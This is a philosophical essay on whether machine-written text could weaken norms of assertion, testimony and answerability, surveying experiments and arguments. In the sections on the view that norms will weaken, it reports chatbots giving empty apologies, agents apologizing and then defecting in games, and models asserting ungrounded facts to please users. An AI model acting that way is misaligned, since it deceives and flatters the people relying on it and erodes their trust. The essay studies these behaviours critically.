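# Could machine-written text change what people expect of assertion and testimony?

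## Assertion, testimony and what it would mean for their norms to shift

An assertion is a speech act that presents a claim as true and exposes the speaker to challenge or blame if the claim is false. Philosophers call it testimony when they consider it as a source of belief for the hearer or reader. Most of what anyone knows about history, medicine or last week's meeting comes from testimony, and people can rely on it because they expect certain things of one another when they speak. Language models, the programs behind chatbots and writing assistants, now produce large amounts of text that looks like assertion, often with no identifiable person behind it. To ask whether this text will change what people expect of one another, we need to know what those expectations are and what would count as a change.

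Suppose a colleague tells a manager, "the contract is signed," and he orders the materials. He expects her to be sincere, meaning that she believes what she said. He also expects her to have grounds, meaning that she has seen the signature or heard of it from someone who has. If it turns out that nobody signed, he will hold her answerable, and she will have to explain herself, correct the record and perhaps bear part of the cost. The colleague, in turn, expects default trust, meaning that the manager will take her word without asking for a scan unless he has some reason to doubt it.

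Speakers usually meet these expectations together, but they can meet one without another. An optimist may sincerely believe, without any evidence, that the client has signed. A press officer may read out a well-supported statement while privately disbelieving it. Philosophers disagree about which of these expectations defines assertion.

### What a speaker owes

The current debate goes back to Timothy Williamson, who proposed in 1996 that a single rule governs assertion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Assertion* gives the form of such a rule: "One must: assert p only if p has C." Philosophers disagree about what C is. Williamson says it is knowledge, so a speaker may assert only what she knows. Since nobody can know a falsehood, a false assertion always breaks this rule.

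Much of the case for the knowledge norm comes from the way people talk. "It is raining, but I don't know that it is raining" sounds absurd, although both halves could be true. Telling someone "your ticket did not win" seems improper if the only grounds are the odds, however long. "How do you know?" is a fair reply to almost any claim. Turri, in *Evidence and Argument*, adds that "I don't know" is a good excuse for not answering a question that was not about one's state of mind, and that children of two or three already challenge others by asking how they know.

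The standard objection concerns unlucky assertions, which are false although the speaker had excellent reason to believe them. Suppose the client's lawyer sent a convincing scan of a signature that later proved to be forged. Under Williamson's rule, the colleague who passed on the news acted improperly, which strikes many people as harsh. Defenders of the rule answer that she broke it but had a good excuse. Keith DeRose separates following the rule from reasonably believing that one is following it, and holds that only a failure of the second deserves blame. Critics reply that if a reasonable belief that one knows is enough to escape blame, it would be simpler to make that the rule.

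The justified-belief norm takes up that suggestion and permits speakers to assert only what they believe with good reason. The colleague with the forged scan meets this norm, but the optimist does not. Speakers may need stronger reasons when more is at stake. It is fine to say "There is no cheese in this curry" from memory to a guest who mildly dislikes cheese, but reckless to say it to one with a deadly allergy. The norm's weakness is that a false but well-supported claim satisfies it, though such a claim clearly has something wrong with it. Neri Marsili replies that assertions have an aim as well as a rule. A speaker purports to describe the world as it is, so a false assertion misses its aim even when the speaker did nothing impermissible.

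Jennifer Lackey drops the requirement that speakers believe what they assert. In her best-known example, a teacher named Stella firmly believes in creationism but recognizes that the evidence favors evolution. She tells her pupils that *Homo sapiens* evolved from *Homo erectus*. Lackey thinks that Stella speaks properly, because speakers may assert what is reasonable to believe even if they don't believe it themselves.

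The knowledge norm requires sincerity, grounds and truth. The justified-belief norm requires sincerity and grounds, and Lackey's norm requires only grounds. None of these norms includes answerability in the rule itself, though a speaker may well have to answer for breaking the rule.

Commitment accounts reverse the order and treat answerability as the essence of assertion. Shapiro (2018), in *Commitment Accounts of Assertion*, traces them to Charles Sanders Peirce, the founder of pragmatism, who took the affidavit as his model. A person who swears an affidavit goes before a magistrate and accepts penalties if the statement is false. Peirce thought that every assertion works this way. Outside such formal settings nobody spells out the penalty, but he held that it is just as large. A speaker who turns out to be wrong, without sufficient excuse, loses some of his reputation for truthfulness.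 On this view, the colleague's statement that the contract is signed is an assertion because she made herself answerable for its truth.

In Robert Brandom's version, someone who asserts a claim takes on a duty to justify it when challenged and licenses others to repeat it and build on it. The manager can tell the supplier that the contract is signed and, if asked how he knows, refer the supplier to the person who told him. Both the duty and the license last until the speaker withdraws the claim. Shapiro prefers this to Peirce's account because liability alone does not explain why a speaker owes reasons. A detective who declares "I'll eat my hat if Smith isn't guilty" has accepted a penalty, but if asked for evidence he can perhaps reply "just wait and you'll see", which would not be an acceptable answer from someone who had flatly asserted that Smith is guilty.

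Commitment accounts also offer an explanation of why hearers expect speakers to be sincere and to have grounds for what they say. People do not generally risk a penalty for being wrong unless they believe what they are saying and have reason to believe it. A hearer who sees that a speaker has accepted this risk can therefore infer something about her sincerity and her grounds. If that is right, answerability supports the expectations of sincerity and grounds, and losing it would weaken them as well as make it harder to know whom to blame.

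### What a hearer may assume

The theory of testimony concerns when a hearer is entitled to believe what someone tells them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* describes a long debate over whether hearers may trust speakers by default.

Reductionists, who trace their view to David Hume, hold that a speaker's word is not enough. The hearer also needs positive reasons to think the testimony reliable, and those reasons must not themselves rest on more testimony. Global reductionists require reasons to trust testimony in general, but a hearer can hardly check whether people mostly tell the truth without relying on other people. Local reductionists require only reasons to trust this speaker on this occasion. The manager may have such reasons if the colleague has been right about the last ten contracts. A small child listening to her parents does not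 have them, and it seems that a traveler who asks a stranger for directions to his hotel does not either, though both appear to learn from what they hear. For reductionists, then, the hearer needs grounds as well as the speaker. The hearer also needs evidence that the speaker is sincere, and default trust does not help justify the hearer's belief.

Anti-reductionists, following Thomas Reid, hold that a hearer has a presumptive right to believe what people tell him, which he loses only when he has some reason to think that the claim is false or the speaker unreliable. This easily accounts for the child and the traveler. Critics object that it permits gullibility. In one stock example, a reader has no particular reason to doubt a random blogger's post, but believing it on that basis looks irresponsible. Some anti-reductionists therefore add that the hearer must stay alert for reasons to doubt.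 On their view, a flood of unreliable text of unknown origin would give readers a standing reason to set the presumption aside for text of that kind, but would not refute the presumption itself.

Richard Moran, Edward Hinchman and others defend the assurance view, which holds that both camps misdescribe what happens when one person tells another something. On this view, the speaker does more than supply evidence. She invites the hearer to trust her and guarantees that what she says is true, and her guarantee is at least part of what justifies his belief. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Epistemological Problems of Testimony*, some assurance theorists add that the hearer can acquire a right of complaint against the speaker if the claim proves false. As with Peirce and Brandom, the essential expectation is that the speaker is answerable for what she says.

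Lackey objects to the assurance view with the case of an eavesdropper. Suppose someone in the corridor overhears the colleague's remark. She gave him no assurance, and he has no standing to complain to her later, but he seems to have as good a reason as the manager to believe that the contract is signed. The objection is strong if the question is what justifies belief. But the manager still has a claim on the colleague that the eavesdropper lacks, and that difference is social. A reader of text with no identifiable author is like the eavesdropper, because he may have good evidence but no one to complain to if the text is wrong.

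### What ordinary speakers accept

For a long time philosophers tested these rules mainly against their own intuitions. In *The test of truth* (2013), Turri began asking ordinary speakers about the cases, and several groups have since done the same. Anyone measuring a shift would have to use their results as the baseline.

For *Norms of assertion in the United States, Germany, and Japan*, Kneer (2021) recruited 1,091 people online and questioned them in their own languages. In the first of two studies, participants read about Bob, who has good reason to believe that his colleague Jill drives an American car. Some read that she still drove it, and others that she had switched to a German one. They then answered yes or no to whether Bob, when prompted, should say that Jill drives an American car. Among those who knew that the claim was false, 80 percent in the United States, 75 percent in Germany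 and 83 percent in Japan said that he should. Approval was higher when the claim was true, but Kneer detected no effect of country.

The second study tested whether people need evidence for what they assert. A woman at an airport asks Carlos which gate the flight to Paris leaves from, and he tells her gate 24. In one version he has read this on the departures list. In the other he cannot find the flight on the list and has only a hunch. When Carlos had read the list, 96 percent of Americans, 99 percent of Germans and 96 percent of Japanese approved of his saying so. When he had a hunch, approval fell to 12, 7 and 2 percent. In both versions most participants agreed that Carlos believed what he said, so doubts about his sincerity cannot explain the fall. Kneer concludes that the norm of assertion requires justified belief, and that people who complain about misinformation are objecting to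 a disregard for evidence more than to falsehood itself.

Turri's evidence points the other way. Turri (2021), in *Truth, Fallibility, and Justification*, gave 210 American adults a story about Maria, a watch collector who keeps a detailed inventory. A dinner guest asks whether she owns a 1990 Rolex Submariner, and the inventory shows that she does. When the inventory was right, 93 percent said Maria should tell her guest that she has one, compared with 19 percent when it was wrong through no fault of hers. In a second experiment, with 399 people, Turri asked whether Maria's evidence "actually does" or "only seems to" justify her in saying that she has the watch. "Actually does" was chosen by 83 percent when she had the watch and 10 percent when she did not. If ordinary speakers think of justification this way, a justified-belief norm that tolerates false claims loses much of its appeal.

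Each side has criticised the other's questions. Turri's critics point out that "should" can refer either to what a rule requires or to what would serve a person's goals. *Knowledge is Not Our Norm of Assertion* (Graham 2023) reviews their experiments. Marsili and Alex Wiegmann repeated the watch study, got the same result as Turri, and then asked the people who had said no for their reasons. Of those who could tick several answers, 91 percent said that Maria would fail in her intention to tell the truth, and only 10 percent that she would violate the norms of conversation. When Marsili and Wiegmann changed the story so that Maria had already spoken, and asked whether she should or should not have said it, about 78 percent said she should have. *No Knowledge Required* (Reuter and Brössel 2018) also defends justified belief, and in its version of the study the result reversed when participants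 were asked what Maria was "permitted" to say.

Here too, defenders of the knowledge norm can argue that the speaker broke the rule but had an excuse. Turri had shown that people are reluctant to say that someone broke a rule when she had a good excuse. In his example, a driver is speeding because a mechanic's mistake has left her speedometer wrong. Only about half of participants agreed that she was doing anything incorrect, but well over 90 percent agreed once they could say that she broke the rule inadvertently. Marsili and Wiegmann offered the same option to the 155 people who had sided with Maria, and 90 percent still said that she had broken no rule. With plainer wording, 26 percent answered that she should be excused and 74 percent that she did the right thing.

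Turri also objected to the wording of the questions in Kneer's *The norm of assertion*, an earlier series of American experiments. Kneer had asked a plain yes-or-no question about what Bob should say, but asked about knowledge by contrasting "really knows" with "merely believes." In *Revisiting Norms of Assertion*, Turri repeated the story of Jill's car with different answer options. In the false version, 93 percent said that Bob should make the claim when the alternative was that he "should not," but 22 percent did when choosing between "actually should" and "only thinks he should." Turri's explanation is that the plain options let people answer from Bob's point of view.

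The table puts the main results for false but well-supported claims side by side.

| Story | Question | Share who accept the claim | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maria's watch | Should she tell her guest? | 19% | Turri |
| Maria's watch | Should she tell her guest? | 11% | Marsili and Wiegmann, in Graham |
| Maria's watch | Is she permitted to? | 77% | Reuter and Brössel, in Graham |
| Maria's watch, after she has spoken | Should she have said it, or not? | 78% | Marsili and Wiegmann, in Graham |
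| Jill's car | Should Bob say it? | 65% | Kneer, earlier series |
| Jill's car | Is it appropriate for Bob to say it? | 90% | Kneer, earlier series |
| Jill's car | Should Bob say it? | 75–83% | Kneer, three countries |
| Jill's car | Should he, or should he not? | 93% | Turri |
| Jill's car | Actually should, or only thinks he should? | 22% | Turri |

The wording of the question affects people's answers, but so does something in the stories. When asked the plain "should" question, 19 percent or less sided with the speaker in the watch story, while 65 to 93 percent did in the car story. Answers about what is permitted or appropriate are steadier, with large majorities siding with the speaker in both stories. A norm that people enforce concerns what they permit, so justified belief is the better-supported baseline. Graham reaches a similar conclusion, that knowledge makes an assertion good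 but people permit assertions with less support. Graham adds that further experiments could still overturn this.

Both camps agree that a hunch is not enough grounds for an assertion, but their agreement covers only grounds. The experiments provide little evidence about sincerity and even less about answerability. Kneer once asked people whether a speaker could be reproached for a claim and found that the answers did not reliably predict whether people thought the claim appropriate, so judgments of impropriety are no substitute for evidence about punishment. In all the stories used in the experiments, a known person answers a direct question. None involves a message that software may have written, which is the subject of a separate line of experiments.

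### When a norm has changed

Williamson meant his rule to define assertion, roughly as the rules of chess define the game. Philosophers call such a rule constitutive, and on the usual understanding it cannot shift. If people began to use declarative sentences under some other rule, they would be doing something other than asserting. Whether a language model can assert anything is a question about rules of this kind.

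A social norm, by contrast, can change while the act remains the same. Graham draws a comparison with professional basketball, where the rule book forbids contact but referees rarely enforce the rule, so a person who knew only the rule book would not know what players can get away with. On the most widely used definition of a social norm, from the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri, people prefer to follow the norm on condition that they hold two expectations. *Game theoretic accounts of norms*, by Bicchieri and Sontuoso, sets these out as an empirical expectation that others will follow the norm and a normative expectation that others think one ought to follow it. The colleague checks for a signature before she speaks because she expects her coworkers to check such things and to think that she should. If she lost either expectation, she would have less reason to check, even if she still privately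 thought that careless claims are wrong.

A norm of assertion has shifted when people in general come to expect something different of those who assert, when they come to expect others to approve of something different, or when they stop penalizing speech they used to penalize or start penalizing speech they used to accept. People can also break a norm more often, or trust one another less, without the norm having shifted, though either change is easy to mistake for a shift.

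Some invented figures show how compliance and trust can both fall while the norm stays the same. Suppose that compliance drops after the firm brings in a new bonus scheme, so that false reports of a signed contract rise from one in a hundred to five in a hundred. Suppose also that acting on a false report costs the firm $50,000, and that checking a report costs $1,000 in time and delay. The expected loss from an unchecked report used to be $500, so the manager sensibly took people at their word. Now it is $2,500, so he trusts reports less and asks for a copy of the contract every time. But the norm has not changed. He still expects ninety-five reports in a hundred to be true, and everyone in the office still thinks that people should check before they speak. A salesman whose report proves false still has to apologize and give back the bonus, and the firm is probably enforcing the norm more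 often than before.

In another case, the rate of false reports is still one in a hundred and the manager still trusts them, but the sales staff now send reports drafted by an assistant program. When a report turns out to be false, the sender says that the software wrote it, and colleagues accept that explanation. After a while nobody expects an apology, and anyone who demanded one would expect colleagues to find the demand petty. The norm has changed, but measuring the error rate or the level of trust would not reveal it.

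In practice the three are connected. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* points out that a preference for conformity leads people to conform only if they also believe others will. That belief survives when five reports in a hundred are false, but it probably would not survive forty. By then the manager's distrust would be a changed expectation about how his colleagues behave, which is a shift. Sguario (2025), in *Assertion as a Normative Act*, argues that something like this has happened in political debate, where opponents treat one another as having no interest in truth, the cooperation that supported the practice of assertion gives way, and politicians no longer have to answer for their factual claims.

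A drop in reported trust, or a rise in false claims, is therefore weak evidence that a norm has changed. Better evidence would be a repeat of Kneer's airport study, with the same story and wording, in which many more than 12, 7 or 2 percent approved of Carlos's hunch. Evidence of a change in answerability would come from what happens to people when a claim they sent turns out to be false.

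## The view that the norms will weaken

People answer for their claims partly because they have something to lose. An employee who wrongly reports that a contract is signed has to keep working for a manager who will remember the mistake. Those who expect the norms of assertion to weaken argue that no one stands to lose in this way when a language model makes a false claim, and that people who regularly read machine-written text will come to expect less of one another.

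### Roy on speech without a speaker

Roy (2026), in *Words Without Consequence*, an essay for The Atlantic, puts the argument most directly. Deb Roy directs the MIT Center for Constructive Communication. His reasoning has five steps:

1. Social disapproval, legal penalties and loss of reputation restrain speech only where there is a lasting agent who can lose something by speaking.
2. A language model is not such an agent.
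3. Its fluent speech still leads people to expect that someone takes responsibility for it.
4. Repeated exposure trains people to accept words that nobody owns.
5. Promises, apologies and advice therefore lose force, including those that come from people.

In a passage that MIT News quotes, Roy writes that the usual penalties presuppose "a continuous agent whose future can be made worse by what they say," and that language models offer "no such locus." Unlike Peirce's speaker, a model has no reputation of its own to stake. The company that runs the model does have one and can lose customers or lawsuits, so Roy's claim is true of the model but not of everyone involved in producing its output.

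When a person apologizes for a serious wrong, she accepts blame and commits herself to not repeating it. Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz (2025) argue in *Chatbot apologies* that a chatbot can do neither, so even its most elaborate apology has no more weight than a bank's recorded apology to a caller on hold. They describe a user who told Microsoft's Copilot that an earlier answer had been wrong and had cost $130. Copilot replied that it was "really sorry," asked what the topic had been, and said that it wanted to "help make things right." It had apologized before finding out what the mistake was, or whether there had been one.

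More recent systems have the same problem. *From Apology to Action* (2026) tested language-model agents in games where players can cooperate or defect, and found that an agent may apologize to its counterpart, pay compensation and then defect anyway. Some models' later conduct matched their words much better than others' did.

A similar complaint is that machines make statements without grounds for them. *The Polite Liar* (2025) gives the example of a model that states "The meeting is at 3 PM" without access to a calendar. The user relies on this as he would on a secretary's word. The paper attributes the problem to reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common training method that uses people's ratings of answers and which it says rewards courtesy to the user more than truth. The complaint applies to only some machine output, since many assistants can now read the user's calendar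 and so have grounds for the statement. But even those assistants, unlike a secretary, don't have to face the user after getting the time wrong.

One remedy would be to label chatbots clearly as non-human, so that nobody mistakes their output for a person's word, but Roy's premises suggest that this would not be enough. People seem to respond socially to machines even without that mistake. *Talking Past the Machine* (2026) describes a line of research, going back to Reeves and Nass in 1996, in which people applied rules of politeness and reciprocity to computers while knowing that they were computers. Magnus and colleagues point out that a user who would call a chatbot's apology empty on reflection may not experience it as empty during the conversation. The training that Roy fears would also work on informed users, since someone who knows that nobody vouches for an answer but acts on it anyway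 for convenience is practicing the acceptance he describes.

Some evidence suggests, however, that people treat human and AI partners differently. *Talking Past the Machine* also cites studies in which users softened their language for human partners but were more direct with AI, and in which politeness toward AI wore off faster than politeness between people. People can also be polite to a machine without expecting it to answer for a false claim. This research therefore only indirectly supports Roy's premise that fluent speech makes people expect responsibility.

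### Srivastava on text without a mind

Srivastava (2025), in *Large Language Models Threaten Language's Epistemic and Communicative Foundations*, is concerned with readers who cannot tell where a text came from, as can happen when it has no label. Srivastava argues that, until recently, readers could assume a human mind had produced whatever they read. This "simple covenant" gave them a reason to pay attention and someone to hold accountable. For example, a judge who reads a moving letter of remorse takes it as evidence that the defendant feels remorse. If a program may have written the letter, it is much weaker evidence, even when the defendant wrote every word.

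Srivastava's concern is with machine text, meaning text that a language model produced, whether or not a person then sends it as their own. When such text passes for human writing, Srivastava calls it an "epistemic doppelgänger," and proposes to measure the reader's uncertainty as authorship entropy. The measure comes from information theory. Entropy is zero when the answer to a question is certain, and it grows as the probability spreads over more possible answers. For a text T, let A be the set of possible authors, consisting of a human, each of several language models, and "unknown." The authorship entropy is then

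H(A|T) = −Σ P(a|T) log P(a|T)

where P(a|T) is the probability that a is the author of T, and the sum runs over every a in A. Srivastava suggests estimating the probabilities from text classifiers, detectors for hidden watermarks, and data attached to the document about its origin.

Suppose a judge in 2015 was 98 percent sure that a person had written a letter and put the other 2 percent on "unknown." The entropy of that judgment is 0.14 bits. A judge today might put 50 percent on a person, 20 percent on each of two language models and 10 percent on "unknown." The entropy is then 1.76 bits, close to the maximum of 2 bits for four possibilities.

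Srivastava expects rising entropy to make people either suspicious of genuine texts or indifferent to where texts come from. Only indifference would mean the norm had weakened, because suspicious readers still care whether someone answers for a claim. Srivastava predicts that institutions will react to lost trust with stricter verification.

Entropy is also a poor measure of answerability. A user who asks a chatbot a question knows which model wrote the reply, so the entropy is zero, yet the reply has no author who can answer for it. A lawyer's signed letter may have high entropy, because the reader can't tell whether she drafted it with a model, but she answers for all of it. Entropy can also mislead about whether a mind produced the text. It is 2 bits when a reader is certain that a model wrote the text but thinks four models are equally likely, and only 1 bit when the reader thinks a person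 and a single model are equally likely.

Srivastava acknowledges that many of these constructs remain speculative. One proposed remedy, a "proof-of-interaction," addresses answerability more directly than the measure does. It is a verifiable record that a person took part in producing a text, and it would let readers trace any published text to at least one accountable human.

### Rini on recordings as a check on testimony

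Before chatbots were common, the philosopher Regina Rini described how technology could loosen the norms of testimony by changing what human speakers can get away with. In *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Backstop* (2020), she starts from the observation that people speak sincerely and competently partly because they fear being known as liars or idiots. Audio and video recordings make that fear more realistic, because someone may be able to check a speaker's account against a recording.

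Recordings sometimes expose false testimony. Richard Nixon denied for months in 1974 knowing about the Watergate cover-up, until he had to hand over a tape on which he ordered the CIA to interfere with the FBI's inquiry. He resigned within weeks. Rini thinks it matters more that recordings deter false testimony. Anyone who describes a public event knows that a phone or security camera may have recorded it, so even people who are not honest by nature have a reason to be careful. She calls this check the epistemic backstop.

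Convincing fake recordings, or deepfakes, could weaken the backstop that recordings provide for testimony, even if they deceive no one. A speaker contradicted by a genuine recording can call it fake, and the public cannot easily rule that out. Suppose that lying about a meeting would save an official $20,000, that exposure would cost him $100,000, and that there is a 30 percent chance that someone recorded the meeting. If the public believes 90 percent of such recordings, the expected cost of the lie is $27,000, which is more than he would save. If the public comes to believe only 50 percent, the expected cost falls to $15,000 and the lie becomes worthwhile, even if nobody has ever faked a recording of him.

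Rini expects the change to come through "backstop crises", her term for public disputes over whether a damaging recording is real. She predicts that after enough of them, speakers would have less reason to be careful, and listeners would have little reason to trust what strangers tell them.

An obvious objection is that testimony has survived even though people have known for decades that anyone can doctor a photograph. Rini answers that people who doubted a photograph could turn to video, and it is hard to see what they would turn to if they doubted the video. "It's not clear to me that there's a ledge after this one," she said in Axios' *Philosophers tackle deepfakes* (2019). She adds that machine learning can supply fakes on demand. In 2016, when a reporter accused Donald Trump's campaign manager of grabbing her arm, the campaign replied that none of the many cameras present had caught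 it. Journalists then found two videos that showed it from different angles. The videos would have been much weaker evidence if anyone could have generated a matching pair overnight.

Rini calls her claims about these crises speculative. She suspects that false testimony became rarer once recording was widespread, but she gives no figures. She also limits this check to public events, since most people do not expect to be recorded at home. Sorell (2022), in *Deepfakes and political misinformation in US elections*, replies that deepfakes' power to do major harm is highly conditional in democracies with sophisticated mass media. Other critics think that Rini misunderstands why people trust recordings.

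Her reasoning also applies to writing, though she does not discuss it. An email is a record of what its sender claimed, and the sender can disown it by blaming the software, much as someone caught on tape can call the tape fake.

### From unowned text to lower expectations

Some of what these arguments assume is already true. Models bear no penalties, and people treat them somewhat like social partners. Machine-written text is also widespread. *Technohybridism* (Liapis and Panagopoulos, 2026) cites estimates that by late 2024 language models had assisted with up to 24 percent of the text of corporate press releases and roughly 14 percent of that of United Nations press releases. But a company or the United Nations still answers for what it publishes, so people can read a great deal of machine text and still have someone to hold responsible for most of it.

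Roy predicts that exposure will train people to accept unowned words, and his conclusion about human speech depends on this prediction. Liapis and Panagopoulos give a reason to doubt that exposure alone could do this. They study how wording and meanings pass from machines into human language, and they argue that generated text changes nothing unless people take it up and keep using it. Even then, a common pattern becomes a norm only when, among other things, people start to treat departures from it as errors.

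If answerability works in the same way, a manager could read chatbot answers for years and still expect as much of his staff as before. The norm would change when the office began to accept "the software wrote it" as an excuse. An employer could cause this faster than any number of private conversations with chatbots, for instance by printing a disclaimer about AI drafting under every email and letting staff use it to avoid blame. But Roy could reply that, on the same account, small effects add up if they persist, so a few years without visible change would not refute him.

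The fact that nobody answers for a text does not show, then, that people will expect less of each other. Callers have listened to the bank's recorded apology for decades, and they do not seem to have concluded that an apology from a friend is worth less. A chatbot's apology may be harder to disregard, because it fits the occasion and uses the words a friend would use. But Roy's conclusion also depends on carry-over, the transfer of habits or expectations from dealings with machines to dealings with people. Liapis and Panagopoulos cite a study reporting that words typical of chatbots seem to be spreading into unscripted speech, but picking up a word is a much smaller change than ceasing to hold people to account.

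Carry-over might also work differently for assertions than for apologies. Magnus and colleagues compare treating a chatbot's output as an assertion to using Orion's belt to point out a part of the sky. The directions work even if nobody believes in the hunter, and people can likewise learn from a reliable answer without believing that the chatbot means it. They find no such use for a pretended apology. Users therefore have good reason to keep accepting factual claims that nobody stands behind, but little reason to keep accepting apologies of that kind. A manager who does well for years on information that nobody vouches for might begin to care less whether his staff vouch for theirs. This is probably the most plausible form of Roy's worry as applied to assertion, but it is still a conjecture.

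Srivastava's and Rini's arguments do not depend on people carrying over their habits with chatbots to each other. A reader who cannot tell a colleague's own writing from a model's has to treat them alike, and a sender who can blame a tool may escape a penalty. But doubt about who wrote a message may lead readers to demand more of the sender, such as a phone call or proof that she checked the facts. Blaming the tool also helps her only if other people accept the excuse, and her manager can reply that she is responsible for the message because she sent it.

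## The view that the norms will hold

Those who expect the norms to hold think that most people will keep enforcing them. For example, a manager might tell a colleague that she is responsible for an email because she sent it, even if a machine wrote it. Their most developed philosophical argument is about video, but it also applies to text.

### Fakes as broken rules

Rini's warning about deepfakes assumes that watching a video is much like seeing the event, so that viewers need to trust the video's maker only once convincing fakes exist. Habgood-Coote (2023), in *Deepfakes and the epistemic apocalypse*, replies that viewers have always depended on other people. Someone watching the news relies on camera crews not to stage scenes, on editors not to mislead by changing a clip's speed, and on broadcasters not to present old footage as new.

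The reply builds on the philosopher Dominic Lopes's observation that people went on trusting news photographs after software made photographs easy to alter. Lopes thinks this is because news and forensic photographers regard manipulation as unprofessional and punish it. On this account, a person who passes off a deepfake as real breaks a rule of the practice, much as a liar breaks a rule of conversation. Each breach makes video somewhat less reliable, but viewers can still learn from it if enough people follow the rule, and the remedy is to enforce it.

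How much compliance is enough remains unclear. Habgood-Coote thinks that viewers keep much of their justification as long as the breaches fall short of catastrophe. He answers the objection that deepfakes are that catastrophe by arguing that manipulation was so common in early photography that the same reasoning would rule out learning from photographs at all. This shows that a practice can survive a lot of faking, but a retoucher in the 1890s could not produce thousands of fakes in an afternoon. He also argued that convincing deepfakes were hard to make, and pointed to clumsy videos of Volodymyr Zelensky and Vladimir Putin from 2022. That argument is now dated, and *Deepfakes*, Cavedon-Taylor's later survey of the debate, describes the technology's output as extremely realistic. The claim about rules can still hold if fakes are convincing, but only if someone catches them.

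### From images to text

Habgood-Coote explains what viewers rely on by borrowing an idea from the philosopher Sandy Goldberg, whose *Epistemically engineered environments* (2020) compares trusting a speaker with trusting an instrument. A manager can blame a colleague who wrongly tells him that the contract is signed, but he cannot blame the office thermometer for a wrong reading. Still, people designed and calibrated the thermometer and were supposed to maintain it, and Goldberg holds that users are entitled to expect those people to do their jobs properly. The user relies on a community to follow its rules, without relying on any one member he could name. Someone relies on a community in the same way when he reasons, "If that were true, I would have heard about it by now." He is counting on newspapers, broadcasters and gossip together to have brought him the news.

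Some text already works like the thermometer. A traveler who reads on a printed timetable that the train leaves at 9:10 relies on the railway's staff to compile the timetable, correct it and take down old copies, rather than on any particular person's word. If the train left at 9:00, he complains to the railway. Shieber's *Toward a Truly Social Epistemology* defends the general point that the warrant for a belief can be spread across a group.

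Now suppose the railway uses a language model to answer travelers' questions. The traveler is in much the same position, because he relies on the developers who trained the model, the engineers who connected it to the timetable and the staff who are supposed to look out for errors. If it gives him the wrong time, one of them has probably failed to do their job. The railway can't excuse itself by saying that no human wrote the answer, any more than it could with the printed timetable. When the colleague sends an email that an assistant program drafted, the manager relies on her as he always did, and also on an office rule that people check drafts before sending them.

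The comparison with photography is weaker in one respect. A camera responds to whatever is in front of it unless someone interferes, so an honest photographer gets much of her accuracy without effort. A language model can produce a departure time without any contact with the timetable. The rules for machine text therefore have to do more than forbid tampering. They must also require someone to connect the model to the facts or check what it produces. On Goldberg's account, as Habgood-Coote presents it, a belief based on an instrument is unjustified, even if true, when the people responsible for the instrument do not follow suitable norms. So the argument identifies what would entitle readers to rely on machine text, but many readers may not be entitled to rely on it yet. It also doesn't help someone reading an unsigned post from an unknown website, who doesn't know which community's rules,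 if any, the post had to meet.

### How hearers check speakers

Rules of this kind survive only if people notice breaches and mind them. Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010), in *Epistemic Vigilance*, argue that people have mental mechanisms for avoiding misinformation from others. They compare trust in conversation to walking through a crowd. Pedestrians do not expect to collide, but they casually watch one another's paths and pay more attention when someone looks drunk or aggressive. In the same way, hearers can usually trust speakers safely because they are monitoring them with little effort.

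As part of this monitoring, a hearer considers whether the speaker is likely to know and whether she has a reason to mislead him. These habits begin early. Sperber and colleagues cite experiments in which three-year-olds preferred informants who had been accurate before, and four-year-olds predicted that a dishonest informant would say something false. Adults are bad at spotting lies from a speaker's behavior, even after training, so readers probably lose little by not seeing the writer's face.

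The rest of the monitoring concerns content. Understanding a claim brings related beliefs to mind, and if the claim conflicts with them, the hearer has to doubt either the speaker or those beliefs. This check works on both human and machine writing, but it catches only claims that conflict with what the hearer already believes. "The contract is signed" is consistent with everything the manager knows, whether or not it is true, and language models are good at producing false claims of this kind.

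Some psychologists think that people accept what they hear before they examine it. Daniel Gilbert and colleagues showed participants sentences such as "A Monishna is a star," supposedly about Hopi words, and then told them whether each was true. Participants distracted at that moment tended to remember false sentences as true. Sperber and colleagues object that participants could infer nothing of interest from a false sentence about a Monishna. When another team used statements whose falsity mattered, such as "Patrick is a good father," the automatic acceptance disappeared.

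Hugo Mercier, who co-wrote *Epistemic Vigilance*, goes further in *How Good Are We At Evaluating Communicated Information?* (2021), arguing against the common belief that people are gullible. On his account, the same mechanisms lead people to reject messages that conflict with what they already think. *Vigilant conservatism in evaluating communicated information* (Trouche, Johansson and colleagues, 2018), which Mercier also co-wrote, suggests that people give others' opinions limited weight because a speaker's interests rarely match the listener's exactly. For *Evaluating Information and Misinformation during the COVID-19 Pandemic*, 1,791 people in six countries judged true and false statements from the media, which researchers attributed to doctors, politicians, social media and other sources. The participants were vigilant overall. However, Trouche and colleagues also found signs that people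 give more weight to an opinion when they meet it repeatedly, and machines can repeat an opinion any number of times.

### What unreliable speakers lose

Being hard to fool protects the hearer, but a norm also requires a penalty for the speaker who breaks it. In *Speakers are honest because hearers are vigilant*, Sperber (2013) argues against Kourken Michaelian that speakers are honest largely because hearers check what they are told. If so, speakers whose false claims are discovered should lose something, and several experiments have found that they do.

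In *Confidence as an expression of commitment*, Vullioud, Clément and colleagues gave participants the same advice from two people, one confident and one hesitant. Participants were more likely to follow the confident adviser, but after learning that the advice was bad, they trusted the hesitant one more. In two of the four experiments, some participants chose instead between a more competent and a less competent adviser. When the advice failed, those who had followed an adviser for her confidence withdrew more trust than those who had followed one for her competence. Peirce's account of assertion would predict this, because the confident adviser had staked more on being right.

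People can escape the penalty if they showed confidence without putting it into words. In experiments reported in *Is Overconfidence a Social Liability?* (Tenney, Meikle and colleagues, 2019), participants compared a confident and a cautious candidate for collaborator or adviser, then learned how each had performed. Confident candidates who did badly came out worse than cautious ones if they had stated their confidence, but better if they had shown it only by their manner, unless it clearly concerned a claim that could prove false. Tenney and colleagues attribute the difference to plausible deniability. An email puts its claims into words, so its sender should be easy to hold to them. But "the software wrote it" offers a different kind of deniability, which these experiments did not test.

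Hearers also care about how the speaker came to be right or wrong. Pozzi and Mazzarella (2023), in *Speaker trustworthiness*, illustrate this with a witness who confidently identifies a passenger in a car accident. In one version he is wrong only because the passenger has an identical twin. In the other he is right, but camera footage shows he never saw the passenger's face. In two experiments, they found that strong evidence restored trust in a confident speaker who was wrong, and that weak evidence damaged trust in one who was right. This agrees with Kneer's finding that people disapprove of asserting a hunch. It also suggests that a manager who learns his colleague forwards drafts without reading them will trust her less, even if the drafts have been correct so far.

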